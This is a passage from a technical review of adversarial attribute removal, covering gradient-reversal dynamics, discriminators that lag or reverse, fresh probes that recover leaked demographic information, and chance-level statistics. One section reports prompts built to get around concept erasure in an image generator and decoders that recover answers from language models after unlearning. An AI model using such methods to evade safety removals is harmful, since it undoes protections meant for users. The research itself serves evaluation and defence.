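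The example shows that the probability of the true class is a poor guide to what an output reveals. Entropy has a similar weakness. A discriminator that gives (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) for every input reveals nothing about the true class, even though the entropy of its output is below the maximum. The ten-speaker output has an entropy of 3.22 bits, only 0.10 bits below the maximum, but it reveals the true class completely because the argmin reading is always right. Entropy guarantees that an output is uninformative only when it is exactly at the maximum.

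### When the discriminator learns too

In real training, the discriminator also changes. On the line, let it give "woman" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−cr)), where c is a weight that it learns, starting from 2. Suppose that both networks use gradient descent with very small steps and the same learning rate. Under gradient reversal, m and c then change at these rates:

dm/dt = −c s and dc/dt = m s, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(cm))

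Here s is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong class. The equations imply that m² + c² never changes, so (m, c) travels around a circle and never gets closer to the centre, where both are zero. When m passes through zero, the accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. Training the discriminator then reduces c until it passes through zero, and the accuracy jumps back to 100%. Starting from m = 1 and c = 2, the accuracy is 100% for about 85% of the time and 0% for the other 15%. Larger steps make the circle grow.

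Tzeng and colleagues (2017) describe this cycle for the wrong-label loss. They write that if the vectors of both domains can move, the discriminator "can simply flip the sign of its prediction in response" once the encoder reaches its optimum. On the line, the wrong-label loss gives a slow inward spiral instead of a circle, so the groups gradually come closer together, but the accuracy keeps switching between 0% and 100%. With a uniform target, m shrinks to zero without crossing it.

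The 2017 paper recommends the wrong-label loss only when one of the two distributions stays fixed. In its method, the vectors for the original domain do not change, and training moves only those for the new domain. Keeping one distribution fixed is harder when removing gender from reviews, because the vectors for women's and men's reviews normally come from one encoder that is still learning.

Roy and Boddeti studied a game with three weights, one each for the encoder, the discriminator and a predictor for the main task. With the predictor's weight set to zero, the other two weights circled the equilibrium under gradient reversal's objective but converged when the objective was to maximise entropy. With a discriminator based on the square of the representation, they converged under both objectives. Gradient reversal can therefore cause cycling, depending on the networks involved, but these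 simple models do not show how often this happens in large ones.

Researchers can reduce the risk of reversed predictions by letting the discriminator learn faster than the encoder. Pittaluga and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for the first 5,000 steps. They then lowered the encoder's learning rate in stages over 860,000 steps, to about a tenth of its original value, and kept the discriminator's constant. Feutry and colleagues alternated between training the encoder and the predictors, with several passes through the data for each. When they updated everything at once, they usually got either light or very strong anonymisation, seemingly at random.

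### Can gradient reversal prevent a network from throwing the game?

In *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, Raff and Sylvester (2018) recommend gradient reversal to avoid reversed predictions. They consider a network with a shared trunk (the encoder) and two branches, one for the main task and one for predicting the attribute. They argue that if researchers penalised the whole network for predicting the attribute correctly, it could learn to recognise the attribute very well and then reverse the answer near the end of the network. The trunk would still contain all the information needed to discriminate.

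This happens in the model on the line. If the encoder and the discriminator both minimise log p_y, then m² − c² stays constant. Starting from m = 2 and c = 1, the discriminator's weight c falls below zero, but m never drops below 1.73. The discriminator ends up always wrong, even though the two groups remain at least 3.46 apart.

Gradient reversal rules out this failure because the attribute branch is always trained to give correct answers. But Pittaluga and colleagues say that the same loss, which they call the negative cross-entropy, still leads the encoder to cause confident mistakes "based on the current state of the classifier". The encoder can reverse the discriminator's answers by moving the vectors to the wrong side of its decision boundary, as in the table. The discriminator will correct this with enough further training, but if training stops first, its final accuracy can be below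 chance.

Neither paper's experiments settle the question directly. Raff and Sylvester measured the difference between the average main-task predictions for two groups. On a credit risk data set, gradient reversal cut this difference from 0.3863 to 0.0006. That is a large gain in fairness by this measure, but it does not show that the trunk has lost the attribute, since the main-task branch could ignore it. Pittaluga and colleagues compared their new loss with the wrong-label loss, not with gradient reversal. The discriminators finished close to 50% accuracy in both cases, although new classifiers trained later recovered much less with the new loss. Their argument about gradient reversal therefore rests on the mathematics, which is correct.

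### The equilibrium and the state that researchers measure

The theory behind these methods concerns the best possible discriminator, which, for a fixed encoder, gives each class its true probability given the vector. Zhao and colleagues show that its cross-entropy is H(A | R). Because the encoder cannot change H(A), maximising H(A | R) minimises the mutual information between A and R. Pittaluga and colleagues derive the same result. If an encoder can remove the attribute completely, then at the optimum the best discriminator gives each class a probability equal to its overall frequency.

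The best discriminator is never worse than guessing, because it could always ignore the vector and get a cross-entropy of H(A) and the accuracy of the majority baseline. So if a discriminator's cross-entropy is above H(A), or its accuracy is below the majority baseline, by more than sampling error can explain, it is not the best one. In the table, H(A) is 1 bit, so a cross-entropy of 3.07 bits shows that the discriminator is out of date. The best discriminator for the same vectors would give the opposite answers and reach a cross-entropy of 0. If the encoder were always trained against the best discriminator, gradient reversal would never reward it for going past zero.

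Descriptions of gradient reversal often mix up the two situations. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* defines invariance as the classifier being unable to identify the keyboard "at equilibrium". This definition is sound, but training can stop at any point, and low accuracy when it stops does not show that the networks have reached equilibrium. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) says that gradient reversal leaves the domain classifier "confused", but its formula maximises the classifier's loss, which rewards confident mistakes instead of confusion.

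In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse the equilibrium of a recent method that uses the wrong-label loss. They retrain the text encoder of an image generator so that prompts for a forbidden concept, such as nudity, get the same vectors as similar but harmless prompts, called anchor prompts. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and D is the probability it gives to "forbidden". The encoder minimises the average of log D over the forbidden prompts only. The game is not zero-sum, because the discriminator's objective also includes the anchor prompts.

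Let q be the distribution of vectors for the forbidden prompts and q′ the distribution for the anchor prompts. Against the best discriminator, the encoder's objective becomes

−log 2 + KL(q ‖ (q + q′)/2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The minimum therefore requires q = q′, and the discriminator then gives every prompt a probability of one half. Farashah and colleagues prove that this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither network can improve by changing alone. The proof assumes that the discriminator can represent any function, and that some encoder can make the two distributions identical while keeping the anchor vectors close enough to their original values.

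If D always outputs one half, the networks may be at this equilibrium, or D may have learned nothing. In both cases the encoder's objective is log ½ whatever the vectors are, so the encoder gets no gradient. A better discriminator exists only in the second case, but we can't tell which case we are in from D's output.

Farashah and colleagues also tried keeping the anchor vectors fixed, as the 2017 paper by Tzeng and colleagues would suggest, but the discriminator's accuracy remained high and the encoder's gradients became uninformative. They therefore recompute the anchor vectors with the current encoder at every step, and add a loss that penalises large changes from the original values. This made training stable in their runs. The proof supports the method's goal, but the stability is an experimental finding that may not carry over to other systems.

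### What a uniform target leaves in place

A uniform target prevents the encoder from lowering its loss by overshooting, but the loss still depends on the current discriminator. Tzeng and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they used their loss to find a representation in which "the best domain classifier performs poorly". But each encoder update in their algorithm uses the classifier from the previous step, which may not be the best.

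Training can therefore end with a discriminator that relies on a number that no longer reveals gender, while another number still does. Suppose both numbers start at +1 for women and −1 for men, and the discriminator uses only the first. An encoder with a uniform target can set the first number to zero for everyone and leave the second unchanged. The encoder's loss is then at its minimum, and its gradient is zero.

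The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. If a linear discriminator computes its scores as a = Wr + b, the gradient of each of the four losses with respect to r is a weighted sum of the rows of W, with weights that add up to zero, so it lies in a space of at most K − 1 dimensions. For gender and a vector of 300 numbers, that is a single direction at each step, and the loss has no gradient in the other 299. As the discriminator learns, it may turn to a new direction, and the encoder can then change the representation along that direction. But if the discriminator stops learning, information in directions it never used can survive. A nonlinear discriminator can use more directions at once, but the encoder still gets a gradient only for changes that affect the discriminator's output.

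Farashah and colleagues showed in an experiment how much this can matter, although they used the wrong-label loss. A text encoder produces one vector for each word or word fragment of a prompt, and each vector also contains information about other words. In one version, the discriminator and the encoder's adversarial loss covered only the words that named the forbidden concept, and in the other they covered all the words. The researchers then tested both versions with prompts designed to get around the removal, and counted an attack as successful if a detector found nudity in the image. On one set of these prompts, attacks succeeded 93.2% of the time against the original model, 28.3% when training covered only the concept words, and 1.2% when it covered all the words. On another set, no attacks succeeded against either trained version, so the remaining information was not equally easy to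 exploit with every set of prompts.

Something similar can happen when an attacker's task differs from the discriminator's. *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* (2019), a study of speech recognition, found that adversarial training made it much harder to name the speaker of a recording, but not much harder to judge whether two recordings came from the same person.

The uniform target also needs adjusting when the classes are not equally common. Roy and Boddeti conclude that the best discriminator's output is uniform at the equilibrium, but this holds only for balanced classes. If women wrote 95% of the reviews and the vectors contained nothing about gender, the best discriminator would give "woman" a probability of 0.95 every time. A domain confusion loss would keep pushing the vectors towards places where the current discriminator outputs 0.5, even though there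 would be nothing left to remove. Feutry and colleagues avoid this by using each class's share of the data as the target. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) uses a uniform target for attributes that are not private, but proposes a target for private ones that accounts for how similar the classes are. Changing the target does not change which information the discriminator uses, only what the encoder does with that information.

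## What does a newly trained classifier find once the encoder is fixed?

A newly trained classifier usually finds more of the attribute than the discriminator's final accuracy suggests. In the main two-class experiments, the discriminators finished within four percentage points of 50% accuracy, but new classifiers trained on the same encoders reached between 56% and 85%. The difference has several possible causes, and few of these experiments can separate them.

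### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg's result on race, where the discriminator scored 49.0% and a fresh probe scored 56.0%, was one of four comparisons. They trained encoders to predict either the sentiment of a tweet's emojis or whether the tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis or the names. Chance accuracy was always 50%. They measured accuracy on 10,000 tweets, which gives a standard error of about half a percentage point.

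| Main task | Attribute | Probe without removal | Discriminator | Fresh probe after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The discriminator column is the fresh probe's accuracy minus the gap that Elazar and Goldberg report. For race and sentiment they report a gap of 5.0 points, not 7.0, which makes sense if they counted an accuracy of 49.0% as 51.0%. They note elsewhere that values below 50% "are as informative as those above it", so the other three discriminators may also have scored slightly below 50%.

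The discriminator's accuracy of 50.5% misleadingly suggests that adversarial training removed almost all information about gender, but the training lowered a newly trained probe's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed demographic information only from the tweets it was trained on. They trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, and accuracy was still between 58.1% and 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, accuracy for race was 59.7%.

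Rare words may explain some of the information that survived. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten systems with different random seeds and selected the tweets for which at least nine of the ten probes correctly identified the author's race. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word can be typical of one group but appear too few times for training to change its vector much.

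### Larger and multiple discriminators

A stronger discriminator might detect information that a weaker one misses, so Elazar and Goldberg widened the discriminator's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. The results were mixed. For gender, 8,000 units reduced the fresh probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units reduced it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no removal. None of the wider discriminators helped with race in the sentiment task.

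Training the encoder against five discriminators at once, each with different starting weights, worked more consistently. Newly trained classifiers then predicted race with 54.8% accuracy, gender with 54.1% and age with 55.7%. With ten discriminators, the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried periodically resetting the discriminator's weights, and training the discriminator for a while before training the encoder against it. Neither change improved on the other methods.

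Adversarial training with several discriminators has had similarly partial success on chest X-rays. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) scores how well a probe recovers demographic information, and an encoder that gives the same output for every image scores about 0.50. The score was 0.961 after ordinary training and between 0.521 and 0.771 after adversarial training, depending on its strength. Only the strongest setting met the study's criterion on test data, and it failed the criterion on development data.

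### Does the leak exist outside the sample?

A newly trained probe can also overstate a leak by learning patterns specific to one dataset. The gender and age labels in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments came from 436 Twitter users. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) and tested the probes on tweets by people not in the training data. Accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age, still significantly above chance.

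They then applied the same probes to other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts. Six of the eight accuracy scores were not significantly different from 50%. Probes for encoders without any removal did no better. For age, their accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less on the others.

Barrett and colleagues' results do not show that the original representations were unbiased, as they suggest, because they never trained a probe on vectors from the new collections. A probe that fails to transfer shows that the revealing patterns differ between collections, but each collection may still have its own. They also did not retest race, where the largest leak had been. Their results do show that a leak measured on a few hundred people may not exist in the same form for everyone else, so researchers should test probes on new people and new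 sources.

### Scenes in photographs

Pittaluga and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained one set of encoders to hide army bases while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and another set to do the opposite. Half of the photographs showed the kind of scene being hidden, so chance was 50%.

They then fixed each encoder and trained new classifiers with the discriminator's architecture until accuracy on validation images stopped improving. They cut the learning rate to a tenth and continued training until accuracy stopped improving again. The table compares the wrong-label loss with their own loss, which treats the opposite of the discriminator's current prediction as correct.

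| Hidden scene | Encoder's loss | Discriminator | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | Wrong label | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Army base | Opposite of prediction | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Airport terminal | Wrong label | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| Airport terminal | Opposite of prediction | 53.6% | 73.5% |

A researcher relying on the discriminators' scores would choose the wrong loss, because the scores were slightly closer to chance with the wrong-label loss, which left far more information in the representation. The lower bound on that information, 1 − h(a), is less than 0.001 bits at an accuracy of 51.1% and 0.37 bits at 84.3%. It is only 0.01 bits at the 56.0% accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's probe.

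Pittaluga and colleagues' own loss did not remove the scenes completely either. In further tests, they hid one of four scenes without choosing any other scene to preserve. Newly trained probes identified the hidden scene with 70% to 81% accuracy, compared with 94% to 98% on the original photographs.

On the original photographs, every classifier passed 90% validation accuracy within 20,000 steps. Classifiers for the hidden scenes often took between 1 million and 4.5 million steps to stop improving. If the researchers had stopped training earlier, the encoders would have looked more private than they were.

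### Lighting on faces and movements of the body

Leaks also occur with more than two classes. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) tried to remove the direction of the light from photographs of 38 people's faces while keeping the people recognisable. There were five directions, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. They used 190 photographs for training and 1,096 for testing.

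*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (2019) compares several methods on this task. A classifier identified the lighting 96% of the time from the raw images. Accuracy fell to 57% with the adversarial training that Xie and colleagues proposed, to 40% with Roy and Boddeti's method of maximising the discriminator's entropy, and to 20% with the paper's own method, which solves for a global optimum. 20% is chance level, but this shows only that this classifier could not identify the lighting.

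Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo (2020), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Invariance Induction from Divergence Minimization Perspective*, cite the lighting experiment as evidence that adversarial training can leave a lot of information in the representation. (They print the accuracy as "0.53%", evidently meaning 53%.) In their own experiments, they tried to remove people's identities from recordings of body movements. Four people took part, and each test of removal used data from three of them, so guessing would be right about a third of the time if the three were equally represented.

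In one such test, a newly trained classifier identified the person 93.9% of the time after ordinary training of the encoder, 63.1% after adversarial training, and 46.2% after training with a new method that Iwasawa and colleagues propose. Each figure is the lowest that method reached without losing more than one percentage point of accuracy in recognising activities. The classifiers trained for only 1,000 steps, and might have identified the person more often with more training.

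Some newly trained probes have found nothing. Xie and colleagues also tried to remove gender or age from three data sets about credit, income and health. A logistic regression trained on the representations did about as well as always choosing the most common class. However, logistic regression can detect only linear patterns, so this probe was weaker than the three-layer neural network that the encoder had learned to defeat. In the chest X-ray study, nonlinear probes found demographic information that linear ones had missed.

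### Reversed, lagging or undertrained

The discriminator can score lower than the fresh probe even if both have the same architecture and training data. Its predictions may be reversed, it may lag behind an encoder that keeps moving the vectors, or it may have had too little training to find a difficult pattern.

Swapping the answers corrects a reversed discriminator, but not always one that lags behind the encoder. If the encoder has just moved all the information about gender from one number in the vector to another, a discriminator that still relies on the first number is right half the time, and swapping its answers doesn't change that. A newly trained classifier can learn to use the second number.

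An undertrained discriminator would do badly even if the encoder had never changed, because some patterns take a long time to learn, such as those that depend on rare words or on combinations of many numbers.

Researchers can test for reversal by freezing both networks and fitting a decoder to the discriminator's output. To distinguish lag from undertraining, they can freeze only the encoder, continue training the same discriminator, and record its accuracy at every step. Accuracy should rise quickly if the discriminator was lagging and much more slowly if it was undertrained.

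Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019) did something close to this second test in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*. Their network predicted from pictures of stacked blocks whether the tower would fall. It tended to rely on a misleading cue they call local stability, meaning whether each block would stay on the one below it if nothing were on top. They trained the encoder against a discriminator that predicted local stability, which they call a stethoscope. Guessing local stability would be right 50% of the time.

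After 120 epochs of adversarial training, Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network and continued training the discriminator. Its accuracy rose back to that of a discriminator that had observed an ordinary network without influencing it. They conclude that the encoder had made the information less accessible by constantly shifting the representation, but had not removed it.

This is good evidence that the discriminator was capable of detecting the information, since the same classifier did so once the encoder was frozen. Lag is the most natural explanation, because 120 epochs of training against a changing encoder had not been enough. But a reversed discriminator would also recover after freezing, and the final accuracy alone can't distinguish lag from reversal.

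Fuchs and colleagues also found that when the encoder's adversarial loss had a very large weight and pushed the discriminator below chance, the network's predictions about whether towers would fall became more strongly correlated with local stability again. They explain that the encoder has to extract information about local stability to get the discriminator's accuracy below 50%.

Reversal explains little of the gap in the experiments on tweets and photographs. Swapping the answers of Elazar and Goldberg's discriminator would raise its accuracy from 49.0% to 51.0%, still five points below the fresh probe. Pittaluga and colleagues use reversal to explain why classifiers recover after the encoder is fixed, but with the wrong-label loss their discriminators finished at 51.1% and 50.1%, so swapping all the answers would have slightly lowered their accuracy. The discriminators may have been reliably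 right about some kinds of photograph and reliably wrong about others, but then a probe would have to learn which kinds they got wrong.

Undertraining was probably part of the problem with the photographs. The discriminators trained for about 860,000 steps, and many of the fresh probes needed more than that even with the encoder fixed. The comparison is rough because the fresh probes started with a learning rate ten times lower. Elazar and Goldberg's design rules out differences in architecture and data, but it can't distinguish lag from undertraining. Restarting the discriminator didn't help, which suggests only that bad starting weights were not the main problem.

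Iwasawa and colleagues observed the discriminator's lag behind the encoder more directly in an artificial data set of three groups of points, one for each class. A discriminator that gives all three classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. During adversarial training, the discriminator's cross-entropy often rose above this value, so it was confidently wrong. Around step 40 its cross-entropy rose sharply, while that of a newly trained probe with the same architecture stayed constant or fell. The encoder was increasing the current discriminator's loss without making the classes harder to tell apart.

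The representation stayed far from complete removal when the discriminator was updated once for each encoder update. It came much closer with eight updates, although training was still unstable. This would be expected if the discriminator had been lagging behind the encoder, but eight updates also give it more training in total.

### Age prediction from gene expression

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found a leak even though each training step updated the discriminator five times and then updated the encoder only twice to defeat it. They predicted the age of mice from gene expression while trying to remove information about the animal's sex, tissue type, sequencing platform and source data set.

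The discriminator's cross-entropy rose and then levelled off, which Paul and colleagues interpret as successful suppression of the attributes. They then trained logistic regression probes on the fixed representation, and trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels for comparison. The probes trained on the real labels still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Their accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial loss got more weight, but not steadily, and the information never disappeared entirely.

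Lag and undertraining are the most likely explanations for the gap in this study. The gap can't be due to a discriminator that was too simple, because this one had several layers with up to 256 units each and should have been able to represent any pattern that logistic regression can find. Reversed predictions don't explain it either. Paul and colleagues found that the squared correlation between the discriminator's predictions and the true attributes fell during training. Reversing the predictions would have kept that value high, since it changes the sign of a correlation but not its square.

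### Answers that a language model no longer gives

Something similar happens when developers try to make a language model forget part of what it has learned. The usual test is whether the model's output still contains the answer it was meant to forget, so nobody needs to train a discriminator.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained new decoders on the vectors inside language models after unlearning. They trained each decoder to produce answers from one layer's vectors, using 80% of the questions the model was supposed to forget, and tested it on the other 20%. One question was what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. The correct answer was 2005. The model answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, depending on which of three unlearning methods had been used, while a decoder trained on a layer near the end produced 2005 each time.

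A model's output can hide information in this way because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every word's score. The last layer computes these scores as V = WR + b, where R is the internal vector. If moving R in a certain direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities do not change, but a new decoder with different weights can still detect the movement. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the information visible in the output shrinks to zero as the last layer becomes insensitive to a direction, however much information the vector itself contains. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so the evidence that it happens in practice comes from the decoders.

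In most of the tests, the decoders recovered more information than the models' outputs revealed. A test of the outputs also suggests that unlearning can leave information in a model. For a set of news articles, one unlearning method reduced a score for verbatim recall from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forgotten material raised it to 41.5.

These results are less precise than those for a discriminator with K classes, because free-form answers have no simple chance level. A decoder could guess some years or names from the question and from the other answers it was trained on. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models with the original, which had learned the material. Applying the decoders to a model that had never seen the material would show how much of their success came from guessing. The experiment also cannot identify a lagging discriminator,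 since most of the unlearning methods did not use one.

### Transfer between domains and privacy

A leak matters less when the goal is to make a classifier work in a new domain than when it is to protect privacy. Pittaluga and colleagues distinguish these goals and argue that, for transfer, it is enough to train against a relatively simple discriminator and keep its accuracy low during training. Privacy requires resistance to an attacker who knows the encoder, can run labelled examples through it, and can train a powerful classifier on the results.

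The theory of domain adaptation supports part of this argument. Let H be the family of classifiers available for the main task. Paul and colleagues give the standard bound on a classifier's error in the new domain:

error in new domain ≤ error in original domain + ½ d + e*

Here e* is the smallest combined error that a single classifier in H can achieve on both domains. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of classifiers in H disagrees. So if the representation reveals the domain only through patterns too complicated to affect these disagreements, the bound does not increase. An attacker is not limited to H and could use those patterns.

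But the divergence in the bound depends on the fixed representation and on the pair of classifiers that reveals the largest difference, whether or not the discriminator found that difference. The bound therefore does not support the idea that it is enough for a discriminator to fail during training. A discriminator from H may also be too simple, because one linear classifier usually can't describe the region where two linear classifiers disagree.

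Paul and colleagues use the same bound to explain why their probes recovered the attributes, arguing that e* may be large even when the divergence is small. A large e* would explain why predictions transfer badly, but not why a linear probe can identify the tissue or the platform when the discriminator cannot. If logistic regression can separate two domains, the discriminator has underestimated the difference between them.

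Experiments on transfer give mixed results. In the study of block towers, adversarial training raised accuracy from 66% to 88% on a harder data set, where the misleading cue no longer matched the right answer. The discriminator could still recover the cue completely after the encoder was frozen, so the network still contained the information but depended on it less. The final layers learn to use whatever helps with the main task, whereas an attacker looks specifically for the attribute.

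Iwasawa and colleagues had less success with ordinary adversarial training. On digits rotated by angles absent from training, gradient reversal averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for a network trained without removing information. On pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches or cartoons, the accuracies were 64.1% and 65.6%. Their own method, which also left less information for fresh probes, reached 94.3% on the digits and 66.9% on the pictures. The differences are small, but they suggest that defeating the current discriminator is not always enough for transfer either.

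If fairness is judged only by a model's predictions, it can also improve without removing demographic information from the representations. For one lung condition in the chest X-ray study, error rates differed little between demographic groups, even though probes could easily recover the demographic information. A hospital that uses only the diagnoses might accept this. But if it shares the representations with a company, that company can train its own probe to recover the information.

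## What is the right chance level for two, ten or a thousand classes?

The chance level for K balanced classes is 1/K, which is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 0.1% for a thousand. With unbalanced classes, it depends on how common each class is and how often the classifier gives each answer. A classifier that guesses can score well above or below its chance level by luck, especially on a small test set, so a low accuracy is hard to interpret without the number of test items.

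### Accuracy when the answers are independent

Suppose a classifier's answer Â is independent of the true class A. The probability that both are class k is then the product of two shares, and adding up these products gives the expected accuracy:

c = Σ P(A = k) P(Â = k)

If the K classes are balanced, every P(A = k) is 1/K. The shares of the classifier's answers add up to 1, so the chance level c is 1/K however those answers are distributed. For example, a discriminator that names the same speaker for every recording scores as well, on average, as one that picks speakers at random.

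If the classes are unbalanced, c is an average of the class shares, weighted by how often the classifier gives each answer. Suppose that women wrote 90% of the reviews in the running example:

| Share of reviews labelled "woman" | Expected accuracy if the answers are independent of gender |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 10% |

The highest possible chance level is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The lowest is the share of the rarest class. A discriminator with 10% accuracy on these reviews may be answering "man" every time, which would give no information, so its low accuracy doesn't show that it is reversed. But if it answers "woman" for half of 1,000 reviews and is right only 40% of the time, its answers do contain information, because independent answers would be right about 50% of the time.

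### Balanced accuracy

An accuracy equal to the majority baseline doesn't show that the information is gone either. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reviews are by women and 100 by men, and a classifier recognises every man but also mistakes 100 of the women for men. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as for always answering "woman". But random guesses with the same mix of answers, 80% "woman" and 20% "man", would be right only 74% of the time on average, so the representation still contains information about gender.

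Balanced accuracy shows the difference. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, defines it as the average recall across classes, where a class's recall is the share of its items that the classifier labels correctly. In the example, recall is 100% for men and 88.9% for women, so the balanced accuracy is 94.4%. Always answering "woman" gives a recall of 0% for men and 100% for women, so the balanced accuracy is 50%.

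With K classes, the chance level of balanced accuracy is 1/K, whatever the class shares. If the discriminator's answers are independent of the attribute, the recall for class k is the share of answers that are k. These shares add up to 1, so their average is 1/K. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, call this property a constant baseline and prove that balanced accuracy has it but accuracy does not. They consider it perhaps the most important of the less obvious properties a measure can have.

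Balanced accuracy can be very noisy if one class is small. With only ten men's reviews in the test set, misclassifying one more of them lowers it by five percentage points. It also can't correct for a classifier that was trained to ignore the small class. Suppose that for a quarter of the reviews, the vector implies a 40% probability that a man wrote the review, and for the rest it implies 0%. Men then write 10% of the reviews overall. If we take the argmax of its probabilities, the best discriminator always answers "woman", because 40% is less than half. Its accuracy is 90% and its balanced accuracy is 50%, both exactly at chance, even though the vector carries information about gender.

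But the vectors still contain a good deal of information about gender. If the researcher gives both classes equal weight in training, the best classifier labels the whole quarter "man". It correctly labels every man and 83.3% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of 91.7%. Its ordinary accuracy falls to 85%, which is below the majority baseline even though its predictions are now informative. Researchers with unbalanced data should therefore weight the classes equally both when training a probe and when scoring it.

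### Scores corrected for chance

Accuracies with different chance levels are hard to compare, so researchers often rescale them:

corrected score = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the accuracy and c is the chance level. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. It is called Cohen's kappa when c comes from the formula for independent answers. An option in scikit-learn rescales balanced accuracy so that chance is also 0 and a perfect classifier still scores 1.

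The lowest possible score depends on the number of classes. If every answer is wrong, a is 0 and the score is −c / (1 − c), which equals −1 / (K − 1) for balanced classes. That is −1 for two classes but only −0.11 for ten, because with ten classes accuracy can fall only 10 percentage points below chance but can rise 90 above it. A score of −0.11 therefore means an accuracy of 44.4% with two classes, which is slightly below chance, and 0% with ten.

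Gösgens and colleagues point out that the lowest possible value of Cohen's kappa also depends on the class shares. Suppose women wrote 90% of the reviews and a discriminator misidentifies every writer's gender. It answers "man" 90% of the time, so c is 0.18 and kappa is −0.22. Swapping its answers would make them all correct, although this kappa suggests only a mild reversal. Balanced accuracy is 0 and its corrected score is −1, the same as if women and men had written equal numbers of reviews.

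### How many test items are enough?

A classifier that guesses among K balanced classes gets n independent items all wrong with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the smallest n for which this probability is below 5%, so that zero correct answers would be significantly below chance in a one-sided test.

| Classes (K) | Chance level | Corrected score at 0% accuracy | Test items needed |
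|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −1 | 5 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.33 | 11 |
| 10 | 10% | −0.11 | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | −0.01 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.001 | 2,995 |

With many classes, the test set needs about 3K recordings, enough for a guesser to get three right on average. These values are minimums. Recordings from the same person are not fully independent, so a test set with few speakers has to be larger. For unbalanced classes, c replaces 1/K in the formula.

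The same reasoning gives a threshold above chance. The probability of at least z correct answers among n, for a classifier that guesses, is

P(z) = Σ (n choose i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = z to n

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, recommend this test to neuroscientists, who often use a few dozen recordings of brain activity to infer what a person was doing or seeing. The two researchers trained classifiers on random noise with arbitrary labels. With fewer than 100 items, accuracy sometimes reached 70% for two classes and 50% for four. The table shows some of their thresholds for significance at the 5% level.

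| Test items | 2 classes | 4 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 58% | 32% | 18% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 28.2% | 15% |

The accuracy must exceed these values. For example, 14 correct answers out of 20 is exactly 70%, but a guesser does at least that well 5.8% of the time.

With many classes, a small test set can show that accuracy is above chance but not that it is below chance. With eight classes and 20 items, six correct answers are significantly above chance, but even zero correct answers are not significantly below it, because random guessing gets every item wrong 6.9% of the time. Testing whether a discriminator is reversed may therefore require more data than testing whether a probe has found something.

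Sampling error also limits what a score at chance can show. Varoquaux (*Cross-validation failure*, 2017) calculates that an accuracy measured on 100 items can easily be seven percentage points too high or too low, even under ideal conditions. The typical brain imaging study in his survey had fewer than 100. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (*Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, 2021) add that comparing a classifier's accuracy with chance can be a weak way to detect a difference between two populations, and that a statistical test designed for the purpose can do better.

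Missing a real effect matters more in attribute removal than in neuroscience, where it means a missed discovery. A researcher who misses a leak may tell users that their data are private. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 56%, as it was for race in one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments with tweets. A test on 100 balanced items would find this significant only about 30% of the time. Raising that rate to 95% would take about 750 items, far fewer than the 10,000 in their experiment.

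### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also measure the chance level instead of calculating it. In a permutation test, they shuffle the labels, which destroys any link with the inputs, then train and test the classifier again. They repeat this many times to get the distribution of accuracies that arise by chance. For example, if the accuracy with the true labels is higher than in each of 99 shuffled runs, it is significant at the 1% level.

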